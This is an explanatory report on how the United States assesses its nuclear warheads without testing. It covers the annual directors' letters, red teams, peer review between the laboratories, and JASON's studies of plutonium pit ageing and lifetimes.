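The method also depends on judgement. If the model is wrong because it represents old materials badly, the two errors are not independent and may reinforce each other. Adding them directly gives 7 + 24 = 31, which exceeds the margin of 28, so the same warhead would no longer pass. The Drell panel's arithmetic for strong links also assumed independence. The laboratories' method also cannot measure a danger that nobody has put on the watch list.

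The laboratories also use the results to help estimate each warhead's reliability. Sandia predicts the reliability of the non-nuclear components, largely from test statistics, and combines it with the figure for the nuclear components. For example, if the non-nuclear components had a 99 per cent chance of working, the nuclear components had a 98 per cent chance, and the two were independent, the whole warhead would work about 97 per cent of the time. Strategic Command uses the actual figures in its war plans. The military services separately calculate the reliability of the complete weapon system.

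### Assessing a warhead and certifying one

Clinton called the new procedure certification, and officials and journalists often still do, but the laboratories use the word more narrowly. A director certifies a warhead by establishing that it meets the military's performance requirements, can survive the conditions between storage and target, and is compatible with its missile or aircraft. According to GAO, the certificate then stays valid until the laboratory withdraws it or the military retires the weapon. In the annual assessment, the director judges whether the warhead still meets the standards it met when first certified.

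Los Alamos tested the W88's design underground, which helps in assessing an unchanged W88. A new design would have no test record, and changes to an old design make its record less relevant. When NNSA refurbished the W88 with new conventional explosive, for example, the laboratories needed evidence that the changed weapon still met its requirements. The annual report has to cite such changes, along with any exceptions the military has accepted.

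The annual assessment uses the original standard, so it does not reopen design decisions such as the choice of conventional explosive for the W88. A Los Alamos director can truthfully report every September that the W88 meets its safety requirements without considering whether those requirements were strict enough. The assessment is therefore good for detecting deterioration but a poor substitute for a review like the Drell panel's.

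### What a director must say about a nuclear test

The Los Alamos director signs the letter after hearing from the managers of each warhead, the red team and the Livermore experts. The law requires the director to state clearly whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem found in the assessment. If one is, the director must identify the specific test and explain why no other option would work. Otherwise, the director must still name any tests that might be valuable and say what the country could learn from them. The director must also describe how ready the United States is to conduct the tests named in the letter.

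This allows a director to express doubt without demanding a test. Directors must also judge whether their scientific tools and the factories' methods are adequate, summarise the red team's findings, list recent investigations of defects, and disclose anything that made the assessment less accurate. Foster's panel had similarly written in 1999 that a successful certification was an accurate one, "not necessarily favorable".

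A director would probably not recommend a test until the laboratory had considered alternatives. Officials told GAO that these include replacing components, refurbishing the warhead, retiring some of the weapons, and asking the military to relax a requirement. If a test became urgent, the secretaries, the president and Congress would hear immediately rather than wait for the annual letter. Preparing a test could take 18 months or more, so the next letter would probably record a decision the president had already made.

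The directors advise only on whether a test is technically necessary. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate that the lack of testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", because he believed Russia and China were testing in secret. He said the government had not decided what any test programme would look like, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Two days later Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, endorsed the latest assessment and saw no need for warhead tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed in May that there was no technical need, but said the president might order a test for "other reasons", according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* by TASS, the Russian state news agency.

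### Why the letters travel unaltered

The directors send their signed letters to the Energy Secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council. The head of Strategic Command, relying largely on advice from a group of mostly retired weapons experts, sends a letter to the Defense Secretary and the council. This letter adds a military view, including whether other weapons could do the job of one that proved deficient.

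The council's staff then prepare an executive summary and a joint letter for the two secretaries to sign. In the cycles that GAO studied, this work took more than five months and included three levels of review. NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the time, but congressional staff valued it because it helped them compare conclusions from year to year.

By 1 February the secretaries must send the president every letter "without change", along with their own conclusions and any comments. (The deadline was 1 March when GAO described the process in 2007.) The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March and may add comments, but has no power under this law to withhold the letters. If the letters do not reach Congress in time, the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March.

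The statute gives no reason for this rule, but the likely purpose is to stop officials from softening bad news. The two secretaries answer for budgets, weapons programmes and the president's policy on testing, all of which could suffer if a director reported a serious fault. In a related provision of the U.S. Code, Congress wrote that advice on the stockpile should be scientifically based and given "without regard for politics". The secretaries may disagree with a director, but they must do so in their own words, and the president and Congress can read both opinions.

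The rule also keeps disagreements visible. In the 2005 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether the scientific tools were adequate. The directors and the head of Strategic Command also disagreed about the long-term need for nuclear tests. The council's summary highlighted both disputes, and readers could check it against the attached letters.

The letter is protected from changes only after the director signs it. Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, wrote in *Developing the Annual Assessment* that nobody can change the letter's specifics once the laboratory has issued it. Before the director signs, NNSA, which also funds the laboratory's work, reviews a draft of the technical report behind the letter. GAO found, however, that NNSA let each director choose the letter's format, apart from the topics required by law. Even so, rules about how the letter is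 delivered cannot stop a director from leaving out a doubt.

### What the public learns now

Mason recalled that several of the early letters from Los Alamos were unclassified and only a few pages long. They dealt only with certification and relied heavily on the staff's recent experience of nuclear testing. In 1999 Foster's panel recommended classifying all future reviews, reports and letters. It listed this among measures to strengthen the search for problems, so it presumably expected people to write more frankly in classified documents. The law now requires everything sent to the president and Congress to be "in classified form only".

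The secret documents have become much longer. The Los Alamos assessment runs to about 100 pages and draws on the work of more than 1,000 people. The public usually sees a short article about the director signing the letter. In 2025, Sandia reported that McGill had signed hers on 22 September, outlined some of the tests, and quoted her as "absolutely confident in the stockpile". Mason published one sentence from his 2020 letter, but it was about the pandemic's effect on the laboratory's work.

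Officials sometimes give the overall conclusion in open hearings, as Correll and Wright did in 2026. Outside audits occasionally reveal more, as when GAO read the reports and made the disagreements of 2005 public in an unclassified account. The laboratories do not publish each warhead's margins and uncertainties or the red teams' objections, so the public can learn that the W88 passed, but not whether it passed as easily as it did ten years earlier.

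## Who checks the laboratories' own assessments?

The weapons laboratories mostly check each other. By law, each laboratory director must use a red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories. NNSA may also ask a rival laboratory to repeat the analysis of a warhead with its own calculations and experiments. Both kinds of team report to the laboratory responsible for the warhead, and neither has a legal right to take a dispute to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. Outside reviewers called the assessment system complacent in 2002, before red teams were required, but in 2015 another group found that review within and between the laboratories was healthy. In the clearest public case of a reviewer changing a result, a British expert found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviews had missed.

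### The panel that asked for red teams

Congress set up John Foster's panel in the defence act for fiscal 1999 to review the annual assessments. Its five members were private citizens with inside knowledge of the weapons programme. Besides Foster, they included Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger, who had been secretary of both defence and energy. The Defense and Energy Departments each paid half the panel's costs, but the law let the panel request information directly from the laboratories and plants and required it to report to the armed services committees in both secret and public form.

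Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) told Congress that the laboratories' assessments were adequate in the short run but would not be in the long run. The laboratories still had experienced staff and relevant test records, but ageing and repairs would eventually make the old tests irrelevant to a given warhead, and nobody knew when.

The panel also criticised how the laboratories responded to possible warhead failures. It thought the system had "become too complacent", because when someone raised a possible failure, people too often found reasons why they should not or could not study it. Panel members knew of cases in which officials had blamed environmental, safety or security rules for long delays to important tests, but did not name the tests. The joint military and civilian groups that manage each warhead also provided little check, because they mostly reviewed what the laboratories had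 written and did not fully examine the parts for which the military was responsible.

The panel used the B61 bomb to show how a better system might work. Los Alamos, as the responsible laboratory, would form a red team from its own staff and anyone else it wanted, such as retired designers. The team would have access to all the information on the bomb and look for a fatal weakness in its inspections, computer codes, nuclear design or production. The engineers in charge of the B61 would have to answer its questions. Livermore would review their work separately and report its conclusions to the directors of both laboratories. The reviewers would also compare the bomb with alternatives, such as a different warhead that had already passed nuclear tests.

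Congress required red teams in December 2002, about nine months after this report. The act also required the directors' letters to cover several other topics the panel had asked for, such as the adequacy of their scientific tools, so the panel very likely influenced the law. Congress did not adopt the panel's proposal that each director assess every warhead type in the stockpile. The law covers only the types for which a director is responsible, so the Livermore director does not have to give Congress a formal opinion on the W88.

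The panel was independent of the laboratory directors but not neutral about the weapons programme. It also wanted a new pit factory, work on advanced weapon concepts, and the ability to carry out a nuclear test within three months to a year. Its criticism of complacency doesn't depend on these proposals, but a reader who opposes new weapons might reasonably discount some of its other advice.

### What a red team can do

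Under the U.S. Code, a red team must review and challenge the laboratory director's assessments and give the director its findings and recommendations. GAO found in 2007 that red teams had considerable freedom to ask questions and could interview laboratory employees without telling managers in advance. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent.

The red teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments or collect their own data. If a team suspected that an explosive was ageing faster than the laboratory believed, for example, it could recommend new measurements but could not make them. A red team is therefore well placed to find weak reasoning in an assessment, but it may miss a fault that the laboratory's evidence does not show.

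Livermore and Sandia shared their red teams' findings with a broad group of laboratory staff, but at Los Alamos, according to one of its officials, only the director and senior weapons managers received them. Restricting the findings may encourage frankness, but fewer engineers then learn what the red team thought was wrong.

### How the legal teams differ from the Drell panel's proposal

The Drell panel proposed a joint red team for each weapon system, with the right to take unresolved disputes to the two secretaries. In 2002 Congress used the same name for a team with less authority, and it later added a second, optional kind called a dual validation team.

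| | Drell panel's red team | Red team required by law | Dual validation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | It was only a proposal | Yes, at each laboratory | No, NNSA's administrator decides |
| Who serves on it? | Laboratory and military experts who did not help develop the weapon | A group that includes experts from both other laboratories | Experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead |
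| What does it examine? | One weapon system, including how the military handles it | The director's assessments and any dual validation results | The condition of a warhead |
| Who hears a disagreement? | The designers, then the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, the two secretaries | The laboratory director | The laboratory responsible for the warhead |

The red team required by law has one advantage over the Drell panel's version. The director's annual letter includes a summary of the team's findings, so Congress gets some account of its objections every year, even if nobody thought them serious enough to take to a secretary. But the director writes the summary, and the law calls for a concise one. If the team thinks the director has played down its concerns, it has no right under this law to send Congress its own account.

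Strategic Command's advisory group partly fills this gap. It tells the commander where it disagrees with the laboratories or NNSA, and both departments receive its report. The group can therefore raise an objection without going through a laboratory director, but it studies the warheads in less technical depth than a rival laboratory can.

### How one laboratory repeats another's work

A dual validation team has to do much more of its own work than a red team. NNSA's administrator does not have to establish a dual validation team, but if he does, the law requires that it have access to all surveillance and underground test data for the whole stockpile. The team must use the relevant data for independent calculations and pursue independent experiments. The director of the responsible laboratory must then summarise the results in the annual letter.

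Members of a dual validation team usually come from the laboratory that did not design the warhead. The W80 cruise missile warhead is an exception, because Livermore is now responsible for the warhead and its team would therefore come from Los Alamos, which designed it.

The laboratories tried a similar review before the law provided for one. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how two separate teams examined the W76 submarine warhead in 1996 and 1997. One came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, the other from Livermore and the Sandia branch next to it. Each team studied the design, the nuclear test history and the inspection records to decide whether the warhead still met its military requirements and which parts needed replacing. The teams were not fully separate, because the Sandia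 groups on both drew mainly on Albuquerque for their component specialists.

This dual revalidation was the first intensive review of a complete weapon after nuclear testing ended. For other warheads, the laboratories replaced it with smaller, less formal reviews, which seemed less cumbersome. The W80 then received a second examination almost by accident, when NNSA gave Livermore the job of refurbishing it in 2001. Livermore's scientists had to build their own computer model of a Los Alamos design and check it against the old tests. Los Alamos later reviewed their work.

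In 2008 NNSA and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore began a more regular exchange, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which Congress later authorised and funded. For the W88, the Los Alamos director chooses questions about the warhead's safety, reliability or effectiveness. A Livermore team then simulates the warhead with its own models and reports directly to the Los Alamos director, who also hears a response from the warhead's design team. The separate briefing that Livermore gives the Los Alamos director each August appears to be part of this process.

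The exchange is close to dual validation, a term in the law, but it isn't publicly clear whether NNSA treats the two as the same. The director whose warhead is under review also chooses the questions. A Livermore team might therefore answer the wrong question very well, although a red team could point out the omission.

### Rivalry as a check

Los Alamos and Livermore have competed since the 1950s, and each has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. At first, scientists mostly reviewed designs with colleagues at their own laboratory. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the National Academies' study, testified that review between the laboratories became much more common after Livermore's first three nuclear tests failed (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016).

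The two laboratories use different computer codes and different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. Both have more confidence in an answer when their results agree, and if the results differ, the scientists have to find out why, which may improve their models. Peercy told Congress that the laboratories' models sometimes give different answers, and that it is then hard to know which is right.

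Agreement between the laboratories is convincing only if they could have made different mistakes. They depend on the same agency for money and on the same records of old nuclear tests. Many employees move from one to the other, and the Energy Department has encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods of analysing data. GAO explains that in 2001 they also began to develop a common framework for measuring margin and uncertainty. Shared definitions make the results easier to compare, but both laboratories may then overlook the same danger.

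An invented example shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose the stockpile has 100 faults and each laboratory misses ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault escapes both (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the second laboratory cuts the number of missed faults by nine-tenths. Now suppose each laboratory still misses ten, but five of these are the same faults, which do not show up in the inspection data both use. Occasionally both miss another one too, so about five faults escape, and the second laboratory roughly halves the number missed.

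The National Academies recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design capabilities and use different methods. They also reported a concern that the laboratories were becoming too alike, and advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels. Foster's panel had gone further in 2002, writing that competition between ideas was the reason for having two design laboratories.

Competition can also make reviewers less candid. In the 2000s the two laboratories produced rival designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the government hoped to certify without nuclear tests. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by NNSA and Defense Department officials. Both designs improved, but the public criticism left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before either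 team had built a prototype. The Academies thought the laboratories should first have reviewed each other's ideas privately and had time to answer the criticisms.

The exchange that began in 2008 avoids this problem because only the director receives the results and no contract depends on them. Current and former directors told the Academies that it works partly because neither laboratory wins or loses. That should make discussion more open, but it also reduces the incentive to find an embarrassing fault. Because the reviews are secret, public evidence can't show which effect is stronger.

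Rival reviewers also need enough experience to recognise a bad design. In 2015 the Academies expected that within about a decade no laboratory scientists would have hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. They recommended competitions in which the laboratories would design and build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. At the hearing, Representative Jim Cooper objected that other countries might see such work as a threat, and that the study had left out the State Department's view. Peercy and his co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, replied that they had kept to NNSA's responsibilities. The committee was unanimous, but Peercy admitted that some of the scientists who reviewed its draft had not fully supported the conclusions. Their comments remain confidential. The dispute seems to have been mainly about building prototypes rather than peer review.

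### The state of peer review in 2015

Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of nuclear weapons work a year, though the three counted them slightly differently. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of reviews involved only the laboratory's own staff. Roughly a quarter included people from other NNSA sites, and another quarter included someone from outside the NNSA complex, such as an academic or a military customer.

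The National Academies judged these review processes "healthy and robust" overall. Scientists wanted their work reviewed because an undetected mistake could be serious as well as embarrassing, and managers clearly valued the reviews. But apart from the annual assessments and major refurbishments, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do with its findings. The Academies' committee asked for short written rules requiring more rigorous review of riskier work. Dahlburg told the House Armed Services Committee that she did not want the rules to become another process that wasted scientists' time.

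Sandia, by contrast, had detailed written rules that called for outside experts, but its reviews of components only occasionally included any. No other American organisation covers the full range of Sandia's work on the non-nuclear parts of a warhead, but Peercy said at the hearing that private companies collectively make the same kinds of parts and can review them. Sandia also has an internal team that assesses the safety and security of its weapon systems and reports to the laboratory's director. Its members all come from Sandia and serve for up to three years. They are separate from the engineers they review but may later have to work with them again.

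The committee's favourable verdict is limited because the laboratories supplied most of its examples of successful reviews and had little reason to volunteer their worst ones. The committee did visit all three laboratories, and NNSA gave it full information. In a separate 2009 report, the National Academies had examined the margin-and-uncertainty method itself and considered it a valuable framework for the annual assessments. The Academies have therefore supported both the main method and the laboratories' checks on its results, while asking for improvements.

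### When a reviewer changed the result

No public case shows a legally required red team or a dual validation team changing a director's annual conclusion. It may have happened, since the directors' letters and the red teams' reports are secret. The public cases come from other technical reviews, and the best-documented one concerns the system that arms and fires a warhead.

Sandia's staff overlooked a mathematical error in their work on a signal in a weapon system's safety design, and in-house reviews also missed it. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds Britain's nuclear warheads, found the error despite never having worked on weapon systems. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. The National Academies did not say which weapon was involved or how dangerous the error was, but the case supports their advice that Sandia should use more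 outsiders.

Los Alamos and Livermore also corrected each other on the properties of plutonium. They had used very different methods to describe its response to pressure, and some of their disagreements had lasted for years. Scientists compared both methods with the experimental data and found where each one fitted and where it failed. The comparison settled some disputes and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations. On plutonium ageing, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had never worked on weapons suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted.

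Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Sandia described a review, apparently of an igniter for the small rocket motor that spins the B61 bomb, that raised a concern the production team did not fully address. The review had not been rigorous enough to persuade the team to spend money on a better solution. In other cases the Air Force or Navy declined to act on reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost, other priorities or the effect on other military systems. The Academies argued that such reviews were still useful because they gave officials more options. But the reviewers could not make the services act, and the public does not know which risks the services chose to accept.

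## What did the JASON scientists find about ageing warheads?

In five studies between 1995 and 2026, JASON found no evidence that ageing had made American nuclear warheads unsafe or unreliable. In 2006 it judged that the plutonium in most types of primary would remain usable for more than 100 years. It has not published a new lifetime estimate since. In 2019 and 2026 it advised NNSA to restore the ability to make pits, so both supporters and opponents of new pit production quote its work.

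### How JASON works

JASON dates from 1960 and does most of its work in an annual summer study, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. JASON chooses its own members, which the Federation of American Scientists considers an important protection because officials cannot skew a study by appointing political allies.

JASON has less control over its questions, which the paying agency sets out in a statement of work. Mello, a critic of the weapons programme, showed why this can matter in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995). The Energy Department had asked JASON to evaluate its plans for maintaining warheads without tests, but not to say which projects were essential or worth their cost. Mello also doubted JASON's independence, because the study's chairman, Sidney Drell, and several other members had close ties to the department. His objection to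 the questions is stronger, since even a fully independent group could not have told Congress which projects to drop if nobody had asked it to compare them.

The non-profit MITRE Corporation employs the staff who run JASON. For years MITRE held a five-year contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The contract did not pay for any particular study, but any government agency could order one through it. The Pentagon therefore kept JASON available to the whole government, including NNSA.

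### The cancelled contract

That contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The Pentagon had invited bids for a new contract, but on 28 March it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for only a single study. The public learned of the cancellation at a House hearing on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper asked NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, whether she knew about it. She replied that NNSA had studies under way with JASON and had an interest in its survival. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that the office responsible for the decision refused to discuss its reasons.

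Later that month NNSA invited bids for its own contract and temporarily took over as JASON's sponsor. Congress then directed the Defense Department to make a new arrangement with JASON, similar to the earlier contracts, and expected a different Pentagon office to manage it. The department still requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for the group's overheads.

JASON survived because another agency needed it and Congress intervened. But NNSA was its sponsor for part of 2019, while JASON was reviewing NNSA's work on plutonium. There is no public evidence that this affected JASON's findings, and that year it criticised NNSA for neglecting research on ageing.

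### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In the summer of 1995 the government was deciding whether a test ban should allow very small nuclear explosions. JASON examined each warhead type the country planned to keep and asked whether tests at various yields would add much to confidence in it. Drell, who had led the 1990 panel on warhead safety, chaired the group of 14. Four of its members had spent long careers at the weapons laboratories.

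Much of their answer depended on boosting. The pit contains a small amount of gas that includes tritium. The gas fuses when the chain reaction heats it enough, which greatly increases the primary's yield. A test too small to ignite the gas therefore leaves out a critical part of how the warhead works. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, judged the possible tests as follows.

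| Nuclear yield, in TNT equivalent | What a test could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds | Whether a warhead is safe if its explosive detonates at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the chain reaction before boosting | Incomplete and possibly misleading |
| Up to about 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Useful only if testing continued indefinitely |
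| More than about 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired warhead works fully | Possibly necessary after a serious, unexpected fault |

Tests of up to 500 tons would be most useful for checking rebuilt primaries, which the laboratories might not produce for decades. A few years of small tests before a ban would improve the computer models but could not check parts nobody had made yet. Permanent testing at that level would defeat the purpose of the ban, so JASON advised the government to prioritize inspecting the stockpile and increasing performance margins. It concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban if the treaty let a country withdraw when its supreme national interests required it.

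The government cleared the summary for release on 4 August, a week before President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions. JASON had given him technical support for that policy on the assumption that the country would develop no new warhead designs and that the government would fund a steady research programme and keep the factories needed to rebuild ageing parts. JASON judged the warheads only against the military's existing requirements, as the later annual assessments did.

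### The replacement warhead and life extension

NNSA soon wanted to go beyond the old designs with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be safer and easier to maintain than existing warheads. Los Alamos and Livermore produced rival designs, and Congress asked JASON for its opinion. Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* explains that, according to JASON, the proposed design used nuclear components that the country had already tested. JASON still found that the certification plan "needs further development", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007). JASON wanted new experiments, better computer tools and a clearer connection between their results and the old nuclear tests.

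JASON's main finding was that the plan was not yet good enough to certify the warhead. NNSA announced the findings under a much more favourable headline, *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007), though its officials could fairly claim that JASON had not rejected the idea.

The alternative was to extend the life of existing warheads. NNSA distinguished three strategies: refurbishment, which replaces worn parts with nearly identical ones; reuse, which takes spare nuclear components from other warhead types; and replacement, which introduces newly designed components. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that the accumulated changes from ageing and repairs had increased the risk to certification. JASON thought the government could extend the lives of current warheads for decades with existing methods.

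JASON qualified this conclusion. It warned that routine inspection of the stockpile was becoming inadequate and that unstable programmes threatened the laboratories' expertise. The military had also changed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. JASON attributed these changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had performed originally, not to ageing, and thought that life extension could restore all but one of the major requirements.

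Improving warheads' safety and security would be harder than preserving their performance. Adding new protective features inside a missile warhead's nuclear package would require reused or replacement components, and installing the features across the stockpile would take more than a decade. JASON asked the government to compare the benefits of this work with those of quicker measures, but did not recommend for or against doing it.

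NNSA complained that some of the public findings looked different without the classified report. Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* reports that, according to congressional staff, NNSA was referring to faults that better inspections might still uncover. The concern was reasonable, and JASON itself had called for better inspections, but the possibility of undiscovered faults does not show that the public findings were wrong.

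Hunter (2010), then director of Sandia, made a more specific objection in a letter to Representative Michael Turner. He argued that JASON had studied mainly the nuclear explosive package, but its findings read as if they covered the whole warhead. Sandia's electronics and other components also age, and suppliers stop making the technology they depend on. Hunter did not believe the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements for them. Sandia had an interest in the answer because it would design those replacements. But the distinction between the explosive package and the whole warhead is sound, since a pit may last a century in a warhead that needs new electronics much sooner.

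### How plutonium ages

Most of a pit is plutonium-239, which is radioactive. When a plutonium nucleus decays, it ejects a helium nucleus and becomes uranium. The two nuclei fly apart and knock nearby atoms out of position. Most of these atoms settle back into the crystal, a process called annealing, but some defects remain. The helium stays in the metal and gathers into tiny bubbles. GAO explains that the bubbles, defects and other decay products can change the metal's strength and how it compresses, and that a primary that implodes differently might not release enough energy to ignite the second stage.

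The decay rate of plutonium-239 is known very precisely. Its half-life is about 24,100 years, so a fraction of 0.693/24,100, or about 29 atoms in every million, decays each year. After 50 years, roughly 1,400 atoms in a million have decayed, each leaving behind a helium atom.

A pit also contains about half a per cent of plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium every 14.4 years. Americium undergoes fission less readily than the plutonium it replaces. If these changes in composition were the only form of ageing, a pit would last several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the warhead's margin. It is harder to predict the effect of the defects and bubbles.

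Scientists initially worried most about void swelling, a known problem in nuclear reactors in which radiation opens small holes in a metal and makes it expand. However, pits use an unusually open crystal form of plutonium, stabilised with a little gallium. Radiation damage should tend to push this form towards a denser one rather than open holes in it. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, found no swelling in any aged sample and good theoretical reasons not to expect it.

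### Making old plutonium in a few years

The oldest plutonium available for study is about 65 years old, so researchers cannot directly observe how a pit changes over a century. The laboratories speed up ageing in samples by adding plutonium-238, which decays roughly 275 times as fast as plutonium-239.

Suppose a sample contains 5 per cent plutonium-238 and 95 per cent plutonium-239. (The percentage is only an example.) Out of every million atoms:

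- 50,000 are plutonium-238, of which about 395 decay in the first year
- 950,000 are plutonium-239, of which about 27 decay in the first year

That makes 422 decays, compared with 29 in ordinary plutonium-239, so the sample initially accumulates damage and helium nearly 15 times as fast. It reaches the equivalent of 150 years in a little over ten, slightly longer than the 10.2 years a constant rate would give, because the plutonium-238 gradually decays.

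The method speeds up decay more than annealing, the process in which displaced atoms move back into place. After ten years, the sample has as much radiation damage as a 150-year-old pit, but its atoms have had only ten years to move back. The sample also produces more heat, which affects how quickly its atoms move. The laboratories keep samples at different temperatures to compensate. JASON found that the samples' density and strength changed in similar ways to those of naturally aged metal, but it still wanted longer experiments in which scientists would heat and cool pieces of the samples to see how annealing affected the results.

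### The 2006 study

The age of the pits became an urgent policy question after Rocky Flats closed in 1989. NNSA proposed a new factory, the Modern Pit Facility, and Martz and Schwartz (2003) wrote that its size and schedule depended heavily on the minimum pit lifetime. A 2003 government planning document used a lifetime of 45 years, and the proposed factory could have made up to 450 pits a year. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022), a group that opposes expanded pit production, JASON had reported in 1999 that experts were discussing lifetimes of 60 or 90 years, and JASON saw no reason to rush a decision on production.

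NNSA asked JASON to judge whether Los Alamos and Livermore had produced scientifically valid lifetime estimates for each warhead type they analysed, and where uncertainty remained. JASON received briefings from July 2004 to June 2006 and reviewed the laboratories' work without running its own experiments. That work consisted of analysis of past nuclear tests that used pits of various ages, measurements on naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and simulations of how primaries would perform as the plutonium aged.

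JASON concluded that most primary types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years as regards aging of plutonium". This covers most types, not all, and excludes other causes of failure such as deteriorating explosive. The 100 years was also a minimum, not a prediction of when pits would fail. The finding is therefore both narrower and more optimistic than the common claim that pits last a century. For types with a minimum of 100 years or less, JASON found that the laboratories had clear remedies.

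The laboratories had been slightly more cautious. They estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, as Arms Control Wonk (2006) reported from NNSA's announcement.

A lifetime in this sense depends on the warhead as well as the metal. JASON defined it as the time until the margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty. In the simplest case, where scientists know how fast the margin shrinks, the formula is

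T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ is the margin of a new pit, U₀ is the uncertainty and S is the margin lost each year.

Suppose ageing reduces the margin of each of two warheads by 0.1 units a year, and the uncertainty for each is 10 units. A warhead that starts with a margin of 30 lasts (30 − 10)/0.1, or 200 years. One that starts with 12 lasts (12 − 10)/0.1, or only 20 years, although its plutonium ages in the same way. If engineers raise its margin to 22, for example by changing the boost gas, its lifetime rises to 120 years. JASON therefore considered plutonium ageing secondary to managing margins.

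Doubt about the rate of ageing also shortens the lifetime. If the rate of 0.1 could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the first warhead reaches the limit when 30 − 0.1T = √(10² + (0.1T)²), or after about 133 years instead of 200. Better research can therefore lengthen the lifetime a laboratory can defend, even though the pit has not changed.

JASON's main scientific reservation was about the strength of aged plutonium. It was stronger in slow laboratory tests, but an implosion deforms plutonium far faster and under much higher pressure, and nobody yet knew how far the slow test results applied under those conditions. Several warhead types also needed more detailed analysis. JASON gave highest priority to having other experts review the current estimates within weeks, and noted in the published report that the laboratories had largely done so.

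Congress later stopped funding the Modern Pit Facility and the replacement warhead. JASON's finding weakened the case for a large factory, although Congress had other reasons to doubt the two projects. In 2012 Livermore reported no unexpected problems in samples aged to the equivalent of about 150 years.

### The 2019 letter

The government returned to large-scale pit production in 2018 with a plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018) reported that a Senate committee then directed NNSA to obtain another JASON study, to cover minimum and likely lifetimes for pits in current warheads and the feasibility of reusing them. Because that was too much for one summer, NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to begin with a short review of progress since 2006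 and decide later whether a full study was necessary.

The resulting letter, dated 23 November 2019, is less than three pages long, with a secret appendix. NNSA (2020) sent it to Congress the following April. JASON considered whether the laboratories' research could support sound lifetime estimates, and what else could protect warheads against uncertainty about ageing. The laboratories had presented their future plan only briefly. JASON thought the plan seemed sensible but said it would need more information to assess it in detail.

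JASON found no impending problem in the stockpile, but complained that NNSA had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade. Experiments had by then confirmed some changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. Like Foster's panel in 1999, JASON warned that the computer models might not be valid for older pits. NNSA's own advisory committee had made a similar complaint about research priorities in 2018.

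JASON listed some ways to increase margins. The laboratories had already changed, or were changing, the boost gas in some primaries. They could also modify the high explosive, though that might take a warhead too far from its tested design. Keeping several warhead types of different ages would reduce the chance that one ageing problem disabled them all.

In the most influential passage of its letter, JASON urged NNSA to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. JASON reasoned that building a factory and a skilled workforce would take a long time. Even in the best case, some pits would be about 80 years old before NNSA could replace them.

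In its letter, JASON neither supplied the lifetimes the Senate committee had requested nor withdrew its 2006 estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) called the letter "conclusory", which seems fair. JASON gave a plausible reason to start producing pits early, but published no calculation of how many the country needed or by when.

### The 2026 study

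The letter did improve the research. Congress ordered a ten-year plan, which NNSA delivered in September 2021 and estimated would cost about $1 billion, excluding major new equipment. In the spending act for fiscal 2024, Congress also commissioned a new JASON study of the research and its likely results. NNSA first tried to withhold the findings in the study's executive summary, but released the full summary in August 2026. It has not made the rest of the report public.

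JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (25 March 2026) is based on information from the laboratories, a military requirements document and reports by NNSA's advisory committee on nuclear security. The evidence was better than in 2006 because the laboratories could now compare new and old plutonium directly and had recalibrated their simulations with recent experiments. Some effects of ageing had begun to appear after 2010. JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on present weapon performance.

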